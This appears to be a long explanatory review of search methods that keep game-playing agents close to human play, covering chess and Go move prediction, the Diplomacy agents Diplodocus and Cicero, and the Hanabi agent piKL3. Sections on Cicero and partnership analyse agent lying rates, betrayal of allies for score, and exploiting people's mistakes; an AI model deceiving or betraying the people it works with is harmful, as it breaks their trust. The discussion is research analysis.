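Each model predicts players of the strength it learned from. The win rates are against the same model without search, over 1,000 games per setting. The accuracies have standard errors of about 0.1 percentage points or less, so Maia1900's improvement from 53.2% to 54.3% is real, but it is only about one more correct prediction in every 90 moves. Search has a far larger effect on playing strength. At c = 2, the setting that predicts best, Maia1900 with search won 88% of the time. Both sides sampled their moves from their policies, which lets a model without search blunder often, but the win rate was still 86% when both strongly favoured their likelier moves.

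Accuracy depends only on the most probable move. Cross-entropy also takes the other probabilities into account. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the agent gave to the move the person played, so lower is better. For this measure, Jacob and colleagues used the exact solution of the penalised objective, because a short search sometimes runs no simulations on the person's move, which would make the cross-entropy infinite. Search lowered cross-entropy from 1.440 to 1.418 for Maia1900 and from 1.388 to 1.359 in Go, so it slightly improved the whole distribution as well as the top choice.

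### Why the gain depends on the player and the penalty

The largest improvement in chess was 0.2 points for players rated in the 1100s, 0.5 for the 1500s and 1.1 for the 1900s. Jacob and colleagues suggest that the improvement grows with rating because stronger players plan further ahead and respond to smaller differences between moves. Results by time limit fit this explanation. For Maia1900, search added 0.8 points in three-minute games and 2.2 in games with 15 minutes per player plus 15 seconds per move, though the second figure comes from few games.

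Search also improved predictions more when the players were stronger than those the model had learned from. This is weaker evidence that people plan the way the program does, because anything that made the model play better might also help it predict stronger players.

A small example helps explain why accuracy falls again when the penalty is too weak. Suppose there are only two moves, and people choose A 60% of the time and B 40%. Under the tree-search penalty, B becomes the more probable choice once its expected reward exceeds A's by 0.4λ. A win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, so at c = 10 B must improve the expected result by about 29 percentage points to overtake A. The threshold falls to about 6 points at c = 2 and about 1.4 at c = 0.5. A good player may well notice a difference of 6 points, but probably not one of 1.4, and a 50-simulation search is unlikely to produce estimates that precise.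 With such a weak penalty, the program often replaces a common human move with one whose advantage the player couldn't see or doesn't exist.

This may explain an earlier result that seems to contradict these. According to Jacob and colleagues, McIlroy-Young and colleagues found in 2020 that adding tree search with a standard engine's parameters made predictions of human chess moves significantly worse. Jacob and colleagues attribute the difference to the parameters, which engine developers choose to win games. Their results support this, since all four models predict worse with search than without it at c = 0.5. The length of the search matters too. With c = 2, 800 simulations give a λ of about 0.07, the same as 50 simulations with c = 0.5. Without a rerun of the earlier experiment, this explanation is likely but not proven.

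### Diplomacy: a choice between prediction and strength

In no-press Diplomacy, Jacob and colleagues used 226 human games to measure how often agents correctly predicted the order a person gave to each unit. They measured strength by playing one agent against six copies of the clone across 700 games. A seventh copy would average 14.3% in the agent's place.

With λ = 0.1, piKL-hedge predicted people about as accurately as the clone did and scored 21.1%. Jacob and colleagues describe this as 1.4 times the clone's score, although dividing the two scores gives nearly 1.5. With λ = 0.001, piKL-hedge scored 52.7%, compared with 46.5% for ordinary hedge and 46.2% for RMBot, which uses regret matching, an older unregularised search method. Its predictions of people were then about 6 points more accurate than those of the unregularised agents, but less accurate than the clone's.

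The penalty can raise the score because it also keeps the simulated opponents close to human play. Without the penalty, search models them as maximising their rewards, which poorly predicts what six clones will do.

Jacob and colleagues also filled all seven seats at random from a pool of eight programs: five earlier agents, the clone, RMBot and one version of piKL-hedge.

| λ | Score against six clones | Score in the mixed pool | RMBot's score in the same pool |
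|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21.1% | 15.6% | 36.8% |
| 0.01 | 44.2% | 29.9% | 31.7% |
| 0.001 | 52.7% | 32.9% | 31.3% |
| 0.0001 | 49.7% | 31.8% | 31.8% |

The best version, with λ = 0.001, leads RMBot by 1.6 points. Each score has a standard error of 0.7, and this was the best of several values of λ, so the lead could easily be chance. The version with λ = 0.1 predicts people as well as the clone does, but it is clearly weaker than RMBot, scoring less than half as much among these players. In chess, one setting gave both the best predictions and a large gain in strength, but in Diplomacy none of the tested settings did.

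Search did not predict Diplomacy players better than the clone at any skill level, either. One possible reason is that this search looks only one turn ahead and then relies on a value network, whereas the chess search follows promising lines for several moves.

Agents that learned by self-play were much worse at predicting people. DORA, which used no human data, predicted 29.1% of orders, and HumanDNVI-NPU, which started self-play from a human-trained policy, predicted 37.8%. The same holds in Go, where three networks from KataGo, a leading program trained by self-play, matched professional moves 35% to 43% of the time. The penalised agents' failure to beat the clone at prediction is a modest shortcoming by comparison.

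### Hanabi: the same predictions, far fewer disasters

For Hanabi, Jacob and colleagues added the penalty to SPARTA, an existing search method for cooperative games. The agent first uses a neural network to guess its own hidden cards. For each possible action, it simulates the rest of the game many times, with the clone making all later moves for both players. The average final score is Q(a), and the agent chooses each action with probability proportional to τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ). Scores run up to 25, so useful values of λ are much larger than in the other games.

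The table gives accuracy on 4,000 human games and average scores when two copies of the agent play together. The agents either sample actions from their policies or always take the most probable action.

| λ | Accuracy | Score, random draws | Score, most probable action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone, no search | 63.6% | 8.81 | 19.72 |
| 10 | level with the clone | 15.23 | 21.98 |
| 2 | 62.4% | 21.63 | 22.93 |
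| 0.5 | 56.0% | 23.11 | 23.72 |
| 0 | 25.3% | 20.23 | 19.98 |

At λ = 10, the agent was slightly more accurate than the clone, but the difference could have been due to chance. Its scores were much higher. Jacob and colleagues looked through the games and found that the agent followed the same signalling conventions as the clone but avoided many of the clone's mistakes, especially those that lose the last life and with it every point. The score can rise this much while accuracy barely changes because every move counts equally towards accuracy, but one wrong play can reduce the score to zero.

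The Hanabi results also give some indirect evidence about coordination. Each searching agent assumes that its partner will play like the clone. Without a penalty, and with both agents taking their most probable action, the team scored 22.78 when one player searched but 19.98 when both did, because each player's assumption about the other was then badly wrong. With the penalty at λ = 0.5, adding a second searcher raised the score from 23.07 to 23.72. Both players stayed close enough to the clone for the assumption to remain useful, and both could correct the clone's blunders.

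### Does search still help stronger models?

The Maia models of 2020 took only the current position as input, and later models of human chess players predict moves considerably better. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) trained a larger network called Allie on 91 million Lichess games. Allie takes all the moves so far as input, and also predicts how long a person would think. Its tree search runs more simulations when it predicts a person would think longer, averaging 50 per move.

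On 884,049 positions, Allie's accuracy was 55.7% without search and 55.9% with it, each with a margin of error of 0.1 percentage points. Accuracy was higher with search for players rated 2300 and above. Search again had a much larger effect on strength. Several versions of Allie played a total of 7,483 games against 2,412 people on Lichess. Against opponents rated around 2500, a level that only about one Lichess player in 250 reaches, Allie performed like a player rated 2136 without search and 2528 with it.

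Better imitation has since produced a larger gain than Allie's search did. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that Maia-3 reached 57.1% on the same positions without any search, using less than a quarter as many parameters as Allie. Its predecessor Maia-2, which *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) uses as a base for modelling individual players, reached 52.0%. Part of Maia-3's advantage comes from using the previous seven positions as well as the current one. Recent moves can reveal a player's plan, and if the plan is a bad one, a search for good moves from the current position can't recover it. The comparison doesn't include Maia-3 with search, so whether a penalised search would improve it is still unknown.

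Some evidence suggests that some form of search still helps predict the very best players. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026), a single-author preprint, uses the chess engine Stockfish to evaluate the 16 moves that a smaller version of Maia-3 rates most likely. A small network then learns from human games how to adjust Maia-3's probabilities using those evaluations. The network learns the balance between habit and reward from data, whereas piKL sets it with a fixed λ. In blitz games by players rated above 3000, accuracy rose from 60.1% to 66.1%.

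To find out how much of this came from search, Carlson trained smaller versions of the system on the same data, with and without the engine's evaluations. The evaluations reduced cross-entropy by 2.3% for players rated 2800 to 2900 and by 9.6% above 3000, while everything else in the system contributed about 0.5%. Blitz positions below 2800 had no engine evaluations, so the small gains there are not evidence about the effect of search.

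The gain above 3000 probably overstates what search would add to a good clone, because Maia-3's predictions are less reliable at ratings that high. Cheating may also inflate the gain, since an engine helps to predict people who secretly use one. Carlson removed bots and accounts that Lichess had flagged, but undetected cheating may remain. A parallel experiment in Go suggests that cheating isn't the whole explanation. There, search reduced cross-entropy by 1.8% for professional games from 2014 and 2015, before professionals could study with superhuman programs, and by 2.2% for games from 2025. For strong amateurs it made practically no difference.

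### What accuracy leaves out

No model can predict every move, because different people choose different moves in the same position. No one knows the highest accuracy a model could reach, so it is unclear how much a model with 57% accuracy could improve. Accuracy also depends only on the agent's most probable move. If people play A 90% of the time in the matching game, an agent that always plays A and one that plays A 90% of the time both have an accuracy of 90%, although only the second reproduces human behaviour.

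Two models with similar accuracy can make different mistakes. In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu (2026) trained two versions of a chess model, only one of which could see the players' clocks. Their overall accuracies were 56.2% and 55.5%. When players had less than 5% of their time left, people blundered on 11.6% of moves, the model with the clock on 11.4%, and the model without it on 9.5%. The chess tests of Jacob and colleagues, like those of Allie and Maia-3, leave out moves made with under 30 seconds on the clock, so they largely miss this kind of error. Allie's opponents often complained about its blunders late in the game, yet Zhang and colleagues found that its predictions were more accurate at that stage than earlier. The players knew they were facing a program, which may have affected their judgement, but a few conspicuous mistakes can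 matter to a person while hardly changing the model's average accuracy.

Accuracy weights all prediction errors equally, but some matter more for coordination. A Hanabi agent that misreads a hint may lose the game, while guessing the wrong one of two harmless discards does no damage. The test positions also all come from games between people, so they don't test how the agent handles the unfamiliar situations its own moves would create, or a partner confused by those moves.

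None of these experiments paired an agent with a human partner. The people who played Allie were its opponents, the Diplomacy agents played against other programs, and the Hanabi agents played with copies of themselves or with the clone.

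## Did these methods produce a Diplomacy agent that plays well among people?

In 2022, two agents built on piKL played Diplomacy among people, and both scored about twice as much as the average human player. Diplodocus played the no-press game, and Cicero played the full game, in which players negotiate by private message before each turn. The scores are good evidence that both agents were strong, but it is harder to tell how much of that strength came from staying close to human play, or whether the agents were good partners.

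### A population of different players

The original piKL gave all simulated players the same λ. Real players vary, and the same person may open from habit and calculate carefully ten turns later. Bakhtin and colleagues replaced the single value with a probability distribution over several values in a new algorithm, DiL-piKL (distributional lambda piKL). In every round of the search, each simulated player draws a λ from the distribution and computes its policy with the same formula as before. The population therefore mixes human-like players, who drew a high λ, with near-optimal ones, who drew a low λ.

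The mixture makes large mistakes more common. Suppose the anchor gives two actions equal probability, and one is a mistake. The table shows how often a simulated player would make that mistake, depending on what share of the game's total score it loses them.

| Cost of the mistake | Every player has λ = 0.01 | Equal mixture of λ = 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 27% | 19% |
| 0.1 | 0.005% | 7% |
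| 0.3 | practically never | 1.2% |

Raising the loss from a mistake from 0.01 to 0.1 makes the mistake about 6,000 times rarer with a single λ, but less than three times rarer with the mixture. People occasionally blunder badly, so the mixture is probably the more realistic model, and Bakhtin and colleagues report that it performed better in practice.

Human-like players can also keep the rest of the population on the human convention. In the matching game where people play A 90% of the time, two copies with λ = 0.1 could get stuck on B. Suppose half the population plays as people do and the other half uses λ = 0.1. Even if all the players with λ = 0.1 are choosing B, a random partner plays A 45% of the time, so B earns only 0.1 more than A. Dividing that by λ gives 1.0, which is less than the human habit of ln 9, or 2.2, so these players return to A. Players with λ = 0.0001 would stay on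 B, because habit has almost no effect on their choices. They would switch only if more than five ninths of the population played as people do, because A would then earn more than B.

The agent doesn't have to play like the population it expects to meet. During the search, it draws its λ from the same distribution as everyone else, because the other players don't know what type it is. For the move it actually makes, it uses a low λ. Several familiar methods are special cases of this arrangement:

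| λ of the simulated players | λ of the agent's own move | Resulting agent |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | Very high | Behavioural clone |
| Very high | 0 | BR-BC |
| 0 | 0 | Equilibrium search without a human anchor |
| Mixed | Low | Diplodocus |

Compared with BR-BC, Diplodocus expects fewer terrible moves from the other players and has less opportunity to exploit the quirks of one particular clone.

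The regret bound for piKL-hedge also holds for each λ in the mixture. Bakhtin and colleagues also prove that in two-player zero-sum games the policies converge to the unique Bayes–Nash equilibrium of the game with penalties. In this equilibrium, the policy for each λ is the best reply, after counting the penalty, to the opponent's policy averaged over the λ values the opponent might have drawn. Unlike the earlier result for piKL-hedge, this theorem covers the policies in the last round, not just their average over all rounds. The expected KL divergence from the equilibrium shrinks roughly in proportion to (ln T)/T, where T is the number of rounds.

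The case for DiL-piKL in Diplomacy depends on experiments, because the convergence theorem doesn't apply to seven players and the regret bound, which does, is loose at realistic settings. With 256 rounds, 50 candidate actions, scores between 0 and 1 and a very low λ, even the best learning rate only guarantees an average regret of at most about 0.12 per round (√(ln 50 / 256)). That is almost as much as the 0.14 each player would score if all seven shared a game equally.

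### How Diplodocus learned

Diplodocus combines DiL-piKL with self-play in a training method called RL-DiL-piKL. One neural network, the value network, estimates each player's final score from the current position, and another, the proposal network, suggests plausible actions. Both start from networks trained on about 46,000 games from the website webDiplomacy, using only moves by players in the top half of the ratings. The policy learned from these games also serves as the anchor, which stays fixed.

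Training repeats the following steps on every turn of a very large number of self-play games:

1. The proposal network suggests up to 50 candidate actions for each player.
2. DiL-piKL runs for 256 rounds on these candidates. The value network estimates where each combination of actions would lead, and the human anchor supplies the penalty.
3. The program stores the position, the policies that the search found, and the score each player can expect under them.
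4. Each player acts according to its policy for a randomly drawn λ, with some extra exploration, and the game moves on.
5. In parallel, the proposal network learns to predict the stored policies and the value network learns to predict the stored scores. The improved networks then replace the old ones in step 1.

Each search looks only one turn ahead, but the value network learns from their results, so information about later turns gradually spreads back to earlier positions. Drawing λ at random in step 4 ensures that the networks train on positions from both human-like and near-optimal play, so neither kind is out-of-distribution later.

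The main benefit may be a better value network. Diplodocus learns its value estimates from players that are still fairly human-like but blunder less than clones, so it can better judge positions that need accurate defence, such as stalemate lines. A stalemate line is a chain of provinces that holds against any attack if every order is right.

Bakhtin and colleagues trained two versions, Diplodocus-Low and Diplodocus-High, each in a population with two values of λ. One value was 0.1 for both versions. The other was 0.0001 for Diplodocus-Low and 0.01 for Diplodocus-High, so Diplodocus-High learned among more human-like players.

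Both versions use the same search when they play. It considers up to 30 likely actions per player, draws each simulated player's λ from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 with equal probability, and chooses the agent's own action with λ = 0.0001. On the first turn, the simulated values instead run from 0.01 to about 0.32, and the agent uses 0.01. Every game starts from the same position, and this stronger penalty makes the agent vary its openings more, as people do.

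At λ = 0.0001, the penalty on the agent's own move matters little unless actions have nearly equal value. If people choose one action a thousand times as often as another, the agent becomes equally likely to choose either when the rarer action has an advantage of only 0.07 percentage points of the total score. Human play influences Diplodocus mainly through its model of the other players and through networks trained among such players. Similarly, in the matching game with a fixed model of people, even a very weak penalty was enough to select the right convention.

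### Results against other programs

The first test filled all seven seats at random from a pool of eight programs plus the agent under test, with 1,000 games per agent. An average agent would again score about 14.3%. All the scores below have a standard error of one point.

| Agent | How it uses human data | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-Low | Starting networks and a fixed anchor | 29% |
| Diplodocus-High | Starting networks and a fixed anchor | 28% |
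| DNVI-NPU | Starting networks; human proposal network throughout self-play | 20% |
| BRBot | Best response to a clone | 18% |
| DNVI | Starting networks only | 15% |
| HedgeBot | Human-trained networks with unregularised search | 14% |
| DORA | None | 13% |

The most informative comparison is with BRBot, which was trained in almost the same way as Diplodocus, but with λ = 0 for one player and clones in the other six seats. This makes it a Diplomacy version of BR-BC. It scored ten points lower than Diplodocus-High, far more than chance would explain.

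The pool may have favoured Diplodocus, however. Five of the eight programs use DiL-piKL, so Diplodocus probably modelled them better than it would model people. Its search and its trained networks probably also contributed to its success, and a further experiment separates their effects. Bakhtin and colleagues found that DiL-piKL did little or no better than ordinary hedge when added to networks trained only on human games, but brought a large improvement when added to networks from RL-DiL-piKL. Unlike DNVI and DORA, Diplodocus-High also continued to predict human moves well as it grew stronger.

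### The tournament with people

For the main test, 62 people played 200 games, each with six people and one agent. They ranged from beginners to experts and came from Diplomacy mailing lists and webDiplomacy. All players were anonymous, and the people knew that every game included an agent but not which player it was. To discourage collusion, the organisers paid them by the hour instead of by result. Each turn lasted five minutes. Diplomacy games begin in the fictional year 1901. These had a 20% chance of ending at the start of each year from 1909 to 1912 and a 40% chance each year from 1913 on.

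The table gives the results, with standard errors, among the 43 participants (including the four agents) who played at least five games. The Elo rating adjusts for the strength of a player's opponents and for which power the player drew, since France, for example, has an easier start than England.

| Participant | Rank by Elo | Elo | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 181 | 27% ± 4 | 50 |
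| Best-rated person | 2 | 162 | 25% ± 6 | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 152 | 26% ± 4 | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 119 | 23% ± 4 | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | −20 | 13% ± 3 | 50 |

In games with Diplodocus, the six people averaged about 12% each, less than half its score. Only two people had higher averages than both versions of Diplodocus, one with 35% over two games and the other with 29% in one. Diplodocus clearly played at the level of the experts in this group, but its lead of 19 Elo points over the best-rated person is far too small to show that it was the better player.

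Diplodocus's lead over BRBot is also within the error. Diplodocus-High led by 4 points, with a standard error of about 5.7 on the difference. With the two versions of Diplodocus pooled, the lead is 3.5 points and the standard error 4.9. If the true gap were 4 points, each agent would have needed about 400 games for the gap to reach two standard errors. The tournament results are consistent with those against other programs, where BRBot was clearly weaker, but can't confirm them.

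DORA's result is clearer. Diplodocus-High led it by 14 points, nearly three times the standard error, and BRBot led it by 10, about twice the standard error. Learning from human games therefore almost certainly helped, although we can't tell from the tournament which way of using them is best. Even so, DORA's 13% is close to an even share, so an agent that had never seen a human game did almost as well as the average person.

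In roughly the first 80 games, the contractor running the tournament also ended games too early, with too many finishing between 1909 and 1911. The agents had trained for the intended endings and the players had been told to expect them, so both had reason to plan for longer games. The early endings could have helped or hurt any of the agents. Bakhtin and colleagues corrected the error when they discovered it, but give no separate results for the affected games.

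### What three experts saw

Three expert Diplomacy players also judged the agents without knowing which was which. Each expert reviewed seven games by each agent, one for each power, and no two experts saw the same games. Two considered Diplodocus-Low the strongest agent, and the third chose Diplodocus-High. Each said they would most like to cooperate with the agent they had judged strongest.

The experts disagreed about the details. One called Diplodocus-Low "exceptional" and another called it "very weak". The expert who found it very weak praised Diplodocus-High's cooperation in one game, while another thought Diplodocus-High showed little interest in cooperating. Some of this disagreement may come from the experts' sets of games being small and separate.

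The experts agreed more about BRBot. All three noticed that it gave nonsensical orders to support other players. One complained that it signalled friendship to every other power at once, which made the signals uninformative, and would still attack them when it had a chance. An agent trained as a best response to a clone could easily learn to do this. If the clone tends to reward any offer of support, offering support to everyone works, but a person can see that the agent is treating all its neighbours the same way. Nobody has tested this explanation. Unlike the tournament scores alone, the experts' comments give some reason to prefer Diplodocus to BRBot as a partner.

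### Cicero adds conversation

The full game makes the problem of conventions harder, because an agent has to respond to people's messages and write ones they understand. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, *Science*, 2022) describes Cicero, Meta's agent for this version. Cicero combines a planner based on piKL with a 2.7-billion-parameter language model further trained on 12.9 million messages from human games.

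The planner controls the language model through intents, which are sets of planned actions for Cicero and the player it is writing to. For training, the researchers used another model to infer an intent for each human message, so that the language model would learn which plans go with which messages. During a game, the planner supplies the intent. For example, if the plan is for Cicero to enter Bulgaria with the recipient's support, the language model may write a message asking for that support.

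Cicero chooses intents and actions as follows:

1. For each of the other players, it computes anchor policies for itself and that player from the board, recent moves and the messages between the two of them. A promise to retreat, for instance, makes a retreat more likely under the anchor.
2. It runs DiL-piKL for each of these pairs to predict what the other player will do, and assumes that the remaining five follow a policy learned by reinforcement learning.
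3. It combines the six predictions, adjusting them because other players may also have coordinated with each other in private.
4. It chooses the action a with the highest value of u(a) + λ ln τ(a), where u(a) is the expected reward against the predicted actions, τ is its anchor policy and λ = 0.003. This is the action that piKL would make most probable.
5. This action becomes Cicero's own part of the intent. For the recipient's part, Cicero considers actions that the recipient is reasonably likely to take, because they follow from the conversation or benefit the recipient, and picks the one that is best for Cicero.

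Cicero repeats this whenever it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn it plays the action from its latest plan. Like Diplodocus, it uses a lower λ for its own action than for the players it models.

The penalty helps Cicero decide how far to trust a message. A model that only imitates people may learn false associations between what they write and what they do. piKL also accounts for whether a player would gain by breaking a promise, so Cicero doesn't need a separate lie detector. In one position, Cicero was playing France and had offered England a truce. When England agreed, Cicero predicted an 85% chance that England's fleet would withdraw, and began moving its own forces away. When England replied with hostility, Cicero predicted about a 90% chance of an attack and stayed to defend. When England agreed but asked Cicero to vacate two important provinces, Cicero withdrew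 its fleet and kept its armies in place.

Cicero's value network also came from self-play with a human anchor. Simulating conversations during self-play would have required an enormous amount of computation, so the researchers trained an anchor on the combined actions of all seven players in human games. Allies in those games often attack together because they have talked beforehand, and the anchor preserves this pattern without simulated messages.

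Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league with five-minute negotiation periods. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents, and it ranked second among the 19 participants who played at least five games. The site notified users that it took part in AI research, but nobody told the players that these games included an agent. One player said in a chat after a game that they suspected Cicero was an agent, but no player said so during a game.

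These results show that the whole system can compete with good human players. No version of Cicero without messages or without piKL played in the league, so the results don't show how much either contributed. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues also point out that Cicero evaluated messages only by their effect on the current turn, not by their effect on its later relationships with other players.

### Cicero wins more than it persuades

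In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) examined how much Cicero's negotiation contributes to its success. They ran 24 games with two to four people each and copies of Cicero in the other seats. This time, the players knew they would face a bot. Players entered their planned moves before each negotiation, so the researchers could later check whether a message had changed those plans.

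Copies of Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. They held 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games even if every seat had had the same chance. For each of the seven powers, Cicero also finished with more supply centres on average than the people who played that power. But a typical game had about four copies, which may have benefited from sharing the same habits, so these games are a weaker test of playing among people than the league was.

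The researchers measured persuasion by counting how often a player adopted a suggested move that was not in their original plan. People and Cicero each made such suggestions in about 8% of their messages.

| Sender | Success with people | Success with Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Cicero | 10.9% | 7.0% |

People were therefore about twice as likely to follow a suggestion from another person as one from Cicero. Part of this gap could be distrust of bots, since the players were trying to identify them. They marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, but only 7.1% of those from people. They also lied more to Cicero themselves, in 5.3% of the messages they sent it compared with 2.0% of those they sent to people. (The paper reports 3.7% and 0.6%, but divides both counts by all messages sent.)

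Cicero seems to have been more honest than the human players. An automatic detector flagged 0.76% of its messages to people as breaking a commitment, compared with 1.5% of people's messages to each other. However, only about half of the flagged cases were real, so the difference is uncertain.

Wongkamjan and colleagues also conclude that players could reliably identify Cicero. They base this on an F-score, which combines the proportion of bots that players found with the proportion of their accusations that were correct. The score rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end. But roughly two thirds of each person's opponents were bots, so a player who accused every opponent would score about 0.8 under the usual formula. The final figure is therefore weak evidence that people could tell bots from humans.

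To test whether Cicero needs to talk, researchers ran 180 games among seven copies, only three of which could send messages. The talking copies gained only 0.2 more supply centres when they sent messages about game actions than when they sent random messages from old games, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9. Playing as France instead of Russia gained 2.8 more centres. Conversation made little difference among copies, but it may matter more with people, who don't share Cicero's habits and may want reassurance before they cooperate.

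Cicero's success seems to depend more on planning than on persuasion. It may be a more reliable ally than many people, but it is less able to persuade others to agree to a joint plan.

### Human data in later Diplomacy agents

Later work has found more efficient ways to use a human anchor. In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to reproduce the policies that piKL-hedge computes, with an older clone called DipNet as the anchor. A full Diplomacy action can combine orders for many units, so DipLLM chooses one unit's order at a time, given the orders already chosen. The value of each order includes the best prospects from the remaining units' orders, weighted by how likely people would be to choose those orders. Xu and colleagues prove that this method gives complete actions the same probabilities as the original piKL target.

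The DipLLM paper reports that its agent beats Cicero in the no-press game with 1.5% as much training data, although Cicero's data had to be estimated from the computing hardware it used. The opponents were other programs, so the result doesn't show that DipLLM plays well with people.

General-purpose language models offer another approach. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) provides software that lets any such model play the full game, and contrasts this with Cicero's need for extensive human game data. These models learned English and much else from human text, but they have no anchor that represents how people play Diplomacy.

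That difference is visible in how they negotiate. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, used a language model to label the tactics in a large set of human games and compared them with those of language-model agents. The agents' tactics differed from people's, and further training made them more similar. Training on general human text therefore hadn't fully taught these models how Diplomacy players negotiate. These results don't establish whether people would find the retrained agents better allies.

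### A high score is not the same as good partnership

In Diplomacy, a player can gain by betraying an ally. If an agent and its ally hold 10 supply centres each and a rival holds 14, sum-of-squares scoring gives the agent and its ally about 25% each. If the agent then takes four centres from its ally just before the game ends, its score rises to 46% and its ally's falls to 8%. Such a betrayal would have raised the average scores reported for Diplodocus and Cicero. None of the tests measured whether an agent's allies did better with it than they would have with a person.

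An agent can also profit from people's mistakes. One of the experts thought Diplodocus-High did this, and described it as tactically excellent but "very much in it for itself". People can also have selfish reasons for wanting to cooperate with an agent. The same expert chose Diplodocus-Low as a partner partly because its changes of alliance seemed predictable and so possibly exploitable.

Diplomacy still tests some of what cooperation requires. An agent that misreads its neighbours' signals will waste its support and provoke unnecessary fights. The experts saw DORA do both, which may help explain why it was only about average with seven players despite being superhuman with two. Diplodocus and Cicero evidently understood people well enough to avoid most of these problems. But their scores also reflect tactical skill and gains made at other players' expense, and only a game in which partners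 share every point rules out such gains.

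## Did they produce a good partner in Hanabi, where all points are shared?

Because Hanabi players share every point, an agent's average score with people is a fairly direct measure of how good a partner it is. In a poster at a workshop of the 2022 NeurIPS machine learning conference, Hu, Wu and colleagues presented piKL3, an agent they built for the two-player game. They compared it with BR-BC in two experiments with people. People scored fairly well with piKL3 and nearly as well with BR-BC, but neither experiment was large enough to show which agent is better.

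The name piKL3 refers to the three steps of the method, each of which uses a penalty for leaving an anchor:

| Step | Purpose | Anchor | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| piKL-IL | Model partners of different skill | Human clone | About 1, 2, 5 or 10 |
| piKL-BR | Learn to play with those partners | Human clone | 0.1 |
| Search during play | Avoid disasters in unfamiliar situations | piKL-BR | 2 |

All three steps start from the human clone described earlier, which averages 19.72 points when playing with itself. Its data came from about 240,000 unfiltered games on the website BoardGameArena, and the training games averaged 15.88 points. The five colours in Hanabi are interchangeable, so Hu, Wu and colleagues randomly relabelled them each time they used a game for training. There are 120 possible labellings, so each game could supply many different training examples.

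### Modelling players of different skill

The clone blends the habits of everyone on the website, so an agent that trains with it never has a strong partner. The first step, piKL-IL (IL stands for imitation learning), produces stronger partners that still use human conventions. It relies on the earlier finding that lowering λ in the search makes play stronger but less humanlike.

1. Each player in a new game draws a λ at random. The draw comes from one of four bell curves, centred on 1, 2, 5 and 10.
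2. On each turn, the player runs the piKL search for Hanabi described earlier, with 10,000 simulations and the clone as the anchor.
3. After 250,000 such games, a new network learns to imitate the moves. It receives the centre of the bell curve as an extra input, which then works as a skill setting.

The new network plays much better than the clone, even though it doesn't search. Paired with itself, it scores 21.81 at λ = 10, 22.06 at λ = 5 and 22.66 at λ = 1. In similar experiments by Jacob and colleagues, two players that searched on every move scored 21.98 at λ = 10 and 23.39 at λ = 1, so the network seems to keep most of the improvement from search.

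The procedure can also be repeated with the new network replacing the clone in the simulations, while the anchor remains the original clone. Hu, Wu and colleagues found one round sufficient. This limited the computing needed, since a single game took about five minutes on one GPU and the full set occupied 500 GPUs for 42 hours.

The skill settings clearly differ in strength, but they may not match real differences between people. Hu, Wu and colleagues didn't compare the network's moves with those of players at different levels. The best evidence is indirect and comes from Jacob and colleagues, who tested how well search predicts human moves in Hanabi. At λ = 2, search was 1.2 percentage points less accurate than the clone over all test games, but only 0.6 percentage points less accurate in games with a final score of at least 20. We would expect this smaller gap if a lower λ resembled stronger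 players. However, high-scoring games differ from others in more than the players' skill, and Jacob and colleagues treat such comparisons as only mildly suggestive.

Even the weakest setting scores about two points more than the clone and about six more than the average human game. The simulated partners therefore range from good to very good.

### Guessing one's own hand

A program has to guess its own hidden hand before it can simulate anything. The original version of SPARTA, the search method that Jacob and colleagues adapted, listed every hand the player could hold and, after each move by the partner, deleted the hands with which the partner would have moved differently. This works if the program knows the partner's policy. But a person will sooner or later make a move that the assumed policy would never make, and the program then deletes every hand on its list and can't continue.

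piKL3 uses a learned belief model instead, a method that Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Learned Belief Search*, introduced to make search cheaper. The belief model is a neural network that reads the game so far and predicts the player's hand, one card at a time from oldest to newest. Each prediction takes account of the cards already predicted. For example, if the network has just guessed that the oldest card is the last remaining red 4, it should not guess a second red 4. It learns from simulated games, in which the true hands are known. During a search, the program samples many hands from the network and throws out any that contradict the hints or the visible cards.

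The approximation lowers scores only slightly when programs play together. *Learned Belief Search* reports an average score of 24.48 with learned beliefs and 24.52 with exact ones when one of two strong agents searched. The learned version took 47 seconds per game instead of 215. Its predictions were noticeably worse than the exact calculation late in the game. With people, the main advantage is that the network still produces a prediction after a surprising move, although it may be a poor one.

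A belief model is only right for the partner policy that generated its training games. Suppose your partner hints red, and you want to know whether your newest card is playable. Before the hint, you thought the chance was one half. If the clone gives this hint 60% of the time when the card is playable and 20% of the time when it isn't, the chance rises to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. Now suppose your partner is also searching, and search has swapped these two percentages. The correct answer is now 25%, but a belief model trained on the clone still gives 75%, so you will probably play the wrong card.

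It is theoretically unsound for both players to search independently. Lerer, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games*, proved that SPARTA never makes a team worse than the policy its players had agreed on, apart from a bounded approximation error, but this guarantee requires correct beliefs. If both players search, each has to work out what the other's search would have chosen for every hand and history the other might have seen. Fickinger, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, put the number of such histories in Hanabi at up to about 10 million.

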